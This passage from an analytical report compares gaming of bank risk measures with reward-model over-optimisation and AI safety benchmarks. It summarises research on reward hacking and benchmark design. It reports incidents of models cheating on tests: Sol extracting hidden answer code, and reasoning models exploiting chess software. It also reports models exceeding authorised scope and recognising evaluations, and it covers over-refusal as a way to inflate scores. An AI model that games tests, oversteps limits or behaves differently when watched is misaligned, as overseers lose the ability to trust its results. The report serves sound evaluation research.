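This shows how closely a design can follow a test, but it isn't clearly gaming. The protection for drivers was real, and every car on the road has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. The Institute had even encouraged makers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly. The rating worked as a measure of the driver's safety but was a poor proxy for the passenger's. A buyer who assumed it applied to the whole car was relying on protection that, in most of these models, was weaker on the passenger's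 side. The tests covered only seven vehicles of one type, so they can't show how common the problem was, and they didn't measure how many passengers it killed or injured.

The Institute began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. It found a similar gap in the back seats, and in 2022 added a back-seat dummy to another of its frontal tests. Nine of the first 15 small SUVs tested this way received the lowest rating. Makers had put better belts and airbags in the front, where the dummies were, and had been slower to improve the back, which had not necessarily become more dangerous. For its 2025 awards, the Institute required at least an acceptable result in the test with the back-seat dummy.

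## Experiments: AI systems trained against a score

Researchers can choose how strongly to optimise an AI system for a score. If they also measure separately what the score stands for, they can see when the two diverge. Nobody can run a similar experiment on banks, because it would mean ordering a group of them to game their VaR twice as hard and measuring what happens to their risk.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. The reward model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score, which is higher for answers people would probably prefer. The developer then trains a language model, an AI system that writes text, to produce answers that score highly, which makes the score a target. The score is an imperfect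 proxy for answer quality because it is based on a limited set of comparisons by fallible people. Over-optimisation means raising the score so far that the answers get worse.

### A score that keeps rising after the answers get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

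The experimenters raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To express how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is:

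KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. The proxy score rose throughout, while the true score (the gold model's) rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the true score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the answers improve at first and β how fast the damage builds up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at d = 5, the best of about 200 billion. Halving β doubles the peak's height and moves it to d = 5.

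Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then held up in a test at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The exact form of the formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the results, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

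Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

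Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. In this experiment the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times along the way gains β × d × ln k over a single long run, so the second round would add much more than the tenth. They did not test the assumptions behind this prediction.

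They suggest two causes for the shape of the curve. Part of any high score is luck, so the answers improve less than the score does. That slows the rise but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may give higher scores for length, and the language model will keep writing longer answers well after length stops helping.

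### Why the shape of the error matters

If an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal curve, the top 1% of answers by score have an average score of 3.77 and an average true value of 1.88. Half of the apparent gain is real, however strict the selection is. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score.

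Now suppose the reward model has a flaw. One answer in 100, good or bad, contains something that adds 20 points to its score, and the other 99 are scored without error.

| Answers kept | Normal error: average score | Normal error: average true value | Rare flaw: average score | Rare flaw: average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
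| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 21.75 | 1.75 |

With mild selection, the flawed score is the better guide. But the top 1% are the answers that triggered the flaw, and they are no better than answers picked at random. With stricter selection, the true value recovers because all the remaining answers triggered the flaw and differ only in quality. If one answer in 10,000 triggered a second flaw worth 200 points, the true value would drop to zero again when selecting the top 1 in 10,000.

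An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as if there were always another, rarer flaw. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever more strictly for a high score brings the average true value back to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

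They also show why a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy tails. Suppose the score is 1,000 points too high for one in 100,000 of the original model's answers. A model that produces such answers once in 100 times gains about 10 points on average, but its KL divergence from the original is only 0.06, less than the 0.19 that results from choosing the better of two original answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach similar results for particular distributions. With a normal error, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates fades only very slowly as selection gets stricter. With a heavy-tailed error and a true value between 0 and 1, the average true value rises and then falls back. For such cases, they derive a rough limit on how strictly to select. If score and true value have a correlation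 of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be harmful, and at a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. This limit would be far too cautious for the normal example above, where the correlation is just 0.71 and selecting the top 1% still works well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. They chose among 100,000 versions of the system using a measure that incorrectly modeled how the user's past viewing affected their preferences, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest measure, 61,099, scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version available would have scored 56,539.

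Independence is a strong assumption, because a reward model may make its largest errors on particularly bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. When the true value G and the error E follow normal curves but are correlated, the real share of the gain is:

real share = [Var(G) + Cov(G, E)] / [Var(G) + Var(E) + 2 × Cov(G, E)]

Let the true value have a variance of 1, as before, but give the error a variance of 4 and a covariance with the true value of −1.5. The scores have exactly the same distribution as in the first example, and the top 1% again average 3.77, but their average true value is −0.94. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart. (Such a score would mislead from the start, unlike the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment. If the true value varies more than the error, the real share is always positive.)

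Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a case where heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst candidates. Strict selection then drives the true value down to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes this happen faster. The danger therefore cannot be judged from the thickness of the tail alone.

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best strings from the search were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point.

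Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the quality of the answers. They acknowledge other explanations, including that their search may have missed the extreme cases or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

### Newer experiments

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-judge design with newer and larger models. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and the imitations were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the imitations on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers.

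They wanted to know how the highest true score depends on the amount of data. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain, which is roughly proportional to:

√(min{ln M, K})

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes ln M, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. More data also helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

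The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest imitation, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also tried randomly corrupted labels, about a third of which were wrong, and found a slightly looser fit.

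The result concerns the height of the peak, and the theory gives an upper limit on the gain, so neither shows how far the true score falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to locate each peak, so a developer who has only the proxy score can't do the same and doesn't know where to stop.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a comparison between reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer and ones that give only a verdict. Those that reasoned did better on fixed test questions, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained a system against them. Embrechts and colleagues made the same point about VaR and expected shortfall, that we can learn little about a measure's robustness against optimisation from its accuracy on a fixed position.

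The true score doesn't always fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

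A score may also rise without any improvement in the true goal. In an experiment by Wahi (2026), which the same paper describes, changing the prompt raised a score for the quality of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects was no better than before.

### How far the results carry

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the proofs that developers need a firm limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate the turning point in advance. The score leaves out many things that matter, and the error can grow along any of them. Maier and colleagues therefore consider a harmful fall a plausible default outcome.

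They are probably right that the turning point is hard to predict without a trusted judge. But their paper has no experiments, and not knowing which case applies doesn't make the worst case the most likely. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although that doesn't rule out a fall in quality if the errors depend on quality. A developer can also pay people to rate sample answers during training, and stop when the ratings drop.

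The gold-judge experiments miss part of the problem because the "true" judge is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a gold model trained on those choices will make the same mistake. The gold model and the models trained to imitate it may also share blind spots, in which case the gold score would overstate how good the answers are.

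Gao and colleagues did not expect their language models to be able to manipulate the score deliberately, but more capable systems may be. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, to win against a chess engine. When the opponent seemed too strong to beat fairly, the models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

The score in these experiments also differs from VaR because it mostly measures how helpful an answer is, and the researchers report its average over many answers. If training made most answers slightly better and one in 10,000 disastrous, the average true score could still rise. The experiments show that optimisation can make a proxy diverge from its goal, but they don't measure how optimisation affects rare, severe harms.

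## Studies of AI safety benchmarks used as development targets

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests whose score people read as evidence that an AI system is safe. To build one, researchers choose a property they can't observe directly, such as unwillingness to help criminals, write tasks that should reveal it, and decide how to score the answers. HarmBench, for example, lists 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used it to measure how often jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, make the model comply.

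A benchmark score becomes a target once a launch, ranking or release depends on it. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the company's most aligned model. As evidence, it cited a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

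Other tests help decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. A developer has a reason to want low scores on these tests, because a model with less dangerous capability needs fewer safeguards.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

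Suppose a model refuses 390 of 410 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 95%. The developer can raise the rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. A model that refused everything would score 100%, but it would also refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous. The developer can also train the model on the 410 requests, so that it refuses those but still answers similar harmful requests.

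A third way to game a safety benchmark is to change how answers are marked. If a program detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that", an answer that opens with such a phrase and then gives the harmful instructions counts as a refusal. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend that testers state how they mark partial answers and report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

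The rate also depends on how hard the testers try. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 5% chance per attempt, success is almost certain. Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies of one prompt tend to fail together, while a user who learns from each refusal may do better than this calculation implies. A user can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages, and a test that sends only one message per conversation doesn't cover this.

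Rare failures are also easy to miss. Even if the model refuses all 410 requests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence). If one harmful request in 10,000 triggers a particular flaw, a random sample of 410 has only a 4% chance of including such a request. And the list leaves out any kind of harm its designers didn't think of.

Refusals also differ in how much they matter. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combine refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real conversations:

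harmful answers per message = (1 − refusal rate) × share of messages in the category

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million messages | Harmful answers per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

(Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows, which doesn't fit their own formula. The figures here follow the formula.)

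The four refusal rates average 89.6%, and the model gives about 10,600 harmful answers per million messages. If the developer made the model refuse every request about self-harm and hate, the average would rise by 1.8 points and there would be 80 fewer harmful answers per million messages. Increasing the refusal rate for sexual content by 7.1 points would also raise the average by 1.8 points, but it would prevent about 4,200 harmful answers per million messages. A developer who cares only about the average will choose whichever change is easier.

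The count doesn't measure harm either, since one answer that helps someone injure themselves may be worse than hundreds of explicit stories. Yu and colleagues tried to account for both frequency and severity in a trial benchmark of answers to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on assumptions about who uses which product and how often, and Yu and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

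### Capability gains reported as safety

A safety score may also rise only because the model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers or researchers present such gains as progress in safety. In 2024 they tested how closely scores on common safety benchmarks rose with general capability.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and then combined the results:

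capability score of a model = sum over the benchmarks of [weight × rescaled score]

They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the single combination that captures the most variation between models, in this case about 71%. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

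| Test (a higher score means safer) | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
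| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability and the computing power used in training. Scores on refusal tests with jailbreaks do not, so a developer couldn't expect to improve them just by training a larger model.

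The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In a simple version, it has two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in chat models, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

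A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits users. But they also tend to know more that would help someone build a weapon, so a developer who trains a larger model can expect a better score on TruthfulQA and a worse one on WMDP. If the developer publishes only the TruthfulQA score, readers may think the model has become safer overall.

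Ren and colleagues give an example of this kind of misreading from BBQ, a test of social bias. In one set of BBQ questions, the context settles the answer. The test's designers included this set as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and scores on it closely follow capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure.

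With 26 models, the correlations are uncertain. A measured correlation of −31% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −60% to +10%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern, so Ren and colleagues recommend measuring it again as methods change. Their study compares models at one point in time, so it can't show whether a benchmark becomes a worse measure once developers target it.

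### Faults in the design of benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded by hand what each one tests and how it scores the results.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single, isolated exchanges | 143 | 68% |
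| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Only two of the 210 looked for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Of the 36 that distinguished levels of severity, 14 gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues warn that good scores can create a false sense of security. This is plausible, but their review counts design features and doesn't measure anyone's confidence or behaviour. They describe the counts as indicative rather than precise. Some of the features can also be useful. For example, a developer can use a fixed set of single questions to check whether last week's change made a model worse at refusing them. The result becomes misleading when the developer uses it to claim that the model is safe in long conversations with determined users.

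Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted a larger review, *Measuring what Matters*, which covers language model benchmarks of all kinds. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts assessed construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure, and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence for it. Most papers defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", a common aim of safety tests, is one such contested idea.

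Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Suppose one model refuses 95% of 410 harmful requests and another refuses 97%, a difference of about eight requests. If the two models were equally safe and their failures were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. A ranking would still put the second model first, and its developer could announce an improvement.

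Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the percentages may not apply to safety tests. The review also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at these conferences, which may include some of the tests that matter most to release decisions. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

In a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were so close together that the test could barely separate them. They also cite evidence that changing a prompt's format could move one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That evidence comes from capability tests, and they say researchers still need to check whether safety scores are as sensitive to format.

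Ulurmak and Kurban mainly argue that showing a gap between a score and its goal requires measuring the goal separately, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Stronger optimisation may widen the gap, but it may also improve what people care about, so Ulurmak and Kurban treat the direction of its effect as something to measure.

### Whether developers tune models to safety tests

Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark can lose value even if every developer acts in good faith. Researchers try many training methods, keep those that raise the score, and so gradually select methods that suit that test.

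A related problem may affect mathematics benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, but several models in the Phi and Mistral families did clearly worse on the new ones, probably because they had seen the old problems, or something close to them, in training. The design of Scale AI's test resembles Behn and colleagues' comparison of risk estimates for the same borrower, with and without capital at stake.

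One could do the same for safety by writing new harmful requests to match an old set. A model tuned to the old set should refuse fewer of the new requests. Without such a comparison, it is hard to interpret the fall from 48% to 0% that OpenAI reported for Astra. OpenAI built the test in response to an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or mainly in situations like those in the test.

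Developers do change models in response to safety results. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Safety tests are meant to prompt such changes, and the adjustment would be gaming only if it helped on the test and not elsewhere. None of this is direct evidence that a developer has raised a safety score without making its model safer.

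A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise this.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. This bears on safety because a model that can do long projects alone could also do more damage alone, though the time horizon isn't itself a safety score.

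METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task prohibited. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

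| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers leave out the tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the first method gives a horizon shorter than these tasks and the other two give a longer one.

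Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for someone who wants working software, but it may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly had it not found a shortcut. Someone worried about what a model could do against its developer's wishes has reason to count them as successes, because finding and exploiting a bug is itself a dangerous skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, even though it seems neutral. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

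The estimates were imprecise even before cheating became such a problem. To measure a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and there were few left that the best models couldn't do. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks take 16 hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

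METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. Using other evidence is sensible when a measure is broken, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

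METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, since the models may have learned to hide them. On that reasoning, a score of 0% like Astra's could be very good or quite bad news. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

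### Tests that change decisions

Despite these problems, safety tests can still influence release decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributes the decision to safety concerns. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so the tests evidently influenced its decision. We can't tell from one case how often a developer releases a model despite a worrying result.

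Shared tests also let outsiders compare models. Without them, each developer could choose its own questions, attackers and definition of a refusal. Even with a shared test, a comparison is fair only if the models are tested under the same conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a capability benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Comparing the higher score with a rival's standard result would have been misleading, but because there was a standard version, outsiders could see the difference.

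### How far the parallel with value at risk holds

A refusal rate can mislead in much the same ways as VaR. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure how serious a failure is, single-turn tests don't cover what happens later in a conversation, and a developer can choose a more lenient scoring method, much as a bank can choose a model that produces a lower VaR.

However, VaR is a forecast that a bank can backtest every trading day, and Begley and colleagues needed those backtests to look for under-reporting. A refusal rate of 95% on 410 requests is not a forecast of anything outside the test, so later incidents could not prove it wrong.

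In principle, a developer could turn the score into a forecast with Yu and colleagues' formula. Suppose the formula predicts 100 harmful answers per million messages. An auditor who checks 100,000 randomly chosen messages should find about ten. If the forecast is right and the failures are independent, the auditor will find 20 or more in only about one in 300 such checks, so a count of 20 would be good evidence that the score had made the model look too safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related forecast of misaligned behaviour, based on simulated use of the company's coding tool, Codex, by its own staff. OpenAI could compare such a forecast with the model's later behaviour.

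Harmful answers would be harder to count than trading losses. A bank's accounts show its losses, but someone has to read a conversation to decide whether an answer was harmful. An AI system that does the reading may have the same blind spots as the one that scored the benchmark. Developers also hold most of the records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing developers' internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

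Even good records would provide little information about the rarest harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million messages, a check of 100,000 messages has a 1% chance of including it. The supervisor of a trading desk that makes very rare, very large bets has the same difficulty.

AI developers have one large advantage over banks, which is that they can test the actual model in a new situation thousands of times and see what it does. A bank can calculate what its present positions would have lost in September 2008, but it can't find out how its lenders and customers would behave in another such month. Developers can also replace questions that have become too familiar, which is easy if the questions are short requests that a model should refuse.

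New tests are harder to produce when each task takes a skilled person 16 hours, because somebody has to write the task and check that it can't be solved by cheating. Replacing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping a stable core of questions and changing the rest, but developers then have the most time to learn the stable core.

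## Evidence on defences: floors, penalties, audits and unseen tests

Regulators often adopt a defence against gaming before anyone has tested it. The table lists the evidence for each defence separately from its use in December 2026.

| Defence | Evidence that it reduces gaming | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ES in place of VaR | Theory and simulations | Basel rules; start dates differ by country |
| A floor under banks' own models | Indirect, from German loans | Basel rules; the US would drop it for market risk |
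| Leverage ratio | Theory; data show that banks game it too | In force; looser in the US since 2025 |
| Penalties for exceptions | Theory; mixed bank data | In force since the 1990s |
| Audits | Theory; indirect, from hedge fund returns | Routine for banks; starting for AI developers |
| Secret stress-test models | Mostly argument | The US is giving them up |
| Unseen AI tests | Comparisons of old and new maths problems | Some benchmarks |
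| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | No results yet | Pledges from September 2026 |

### Replacing VaR with expected shortfall

The Basel Committee replaced VaR at 99% confidence with ES at 97.5%. If losses follow a normal curve, the change makes almost no difference, because the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES is 2.34. With fat tails, ES is usually higher, by 11% for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The change therefore mainly affects banks with large losses beyond the old threshold.

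The new rules also recognise that some positions take longer to sell than others, which would have mattered for JPMorgan's credit derivatives in 2012.

ES holds up better than VaR when a bank's model is slightly wrong, but a trader can still get around it by taking on a risk whose loss is rare enough. The studies of exceptions all concern VaR, so we can't tell from them whether ES reduces gaming in practice. Mariathasan and colleagues cite research showing that ES is more sensitive than VaR to how much past data is used, so a bank's choice of data matters more under ES.

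In the EU, the new market-risk rules are due to start on 1 January 2027, after a two-year delay, the longest that EU law allowed. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes a three-year "multiplier" that the European Commission adopted in June to offset the extra capital that some banks would have to hold. The European Parliament and the Council could still object during a scrutiny period of up to six months. The Commission wanted EU banks to compete on equal terms while other countries delayed their rules, according to Avcioglu's *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (2026).

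*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the relief has done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. The permanent rules are still under discussion. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that dealers want these rules to give more credit for diversification across asset classes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to introduce the standard calculation in January 2027 and internal models a year later.

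American regulators proposed the switch in March in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) but had not finalised it by early December. According to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), the package would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 version would have raised them by up to 20%. Bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text.

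### A floor under the banks' own figures

The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from a favourable model, because the bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulator's standard calculation. Suppose the standard calculation gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, so with a capital requirement of 8% it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. Adopting a looser model that gives $50 billion wouldn't reduce that amount. But a bank whose models give $90 billion could still reduce its required capital by $1.4 billion by adopting models that give $72.5 billion.

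The German loan data indirectly support this reasoning. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the same company when their capital depended on the estimate, so they should have less reason to lower the estimate when the floor makes it irrelevant.

A binding floor removes the reward for choosing safe assets. Suppose a bank can make either of two $100 million loans, both with a standard risk weight of 100%. Its models give the safe loan a weight of 30% and the risky one 90%. After expected losses, the safe loan earns $1 million a year and the risky one $2 million.

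| | Safe loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed without a floor | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Return on that capital | 42% | 28% |
| Capital needed when the floor binds | $5.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Return on that capital | 17% | 34% |

Without a floor, the bank earns more on its capital from the safe loan, but when the floor binds, the risky loan pays twice as much. A bank whose models give a figure of $60 billion could replace about $21 billion of safe loans with risky ones before that figure reached $72.5 billion and its capital requirement began to rise.

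The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates that the full set of final rules would raise minimum capital requirements by 1.7% for large international banks. For smaller banks in the sample, the output floor alone would add 3.6%, though a lower leverage requirement would offset much of this. These estimates assume that banks don't change their behaviour, so they don't capture any shift to riskier assets.

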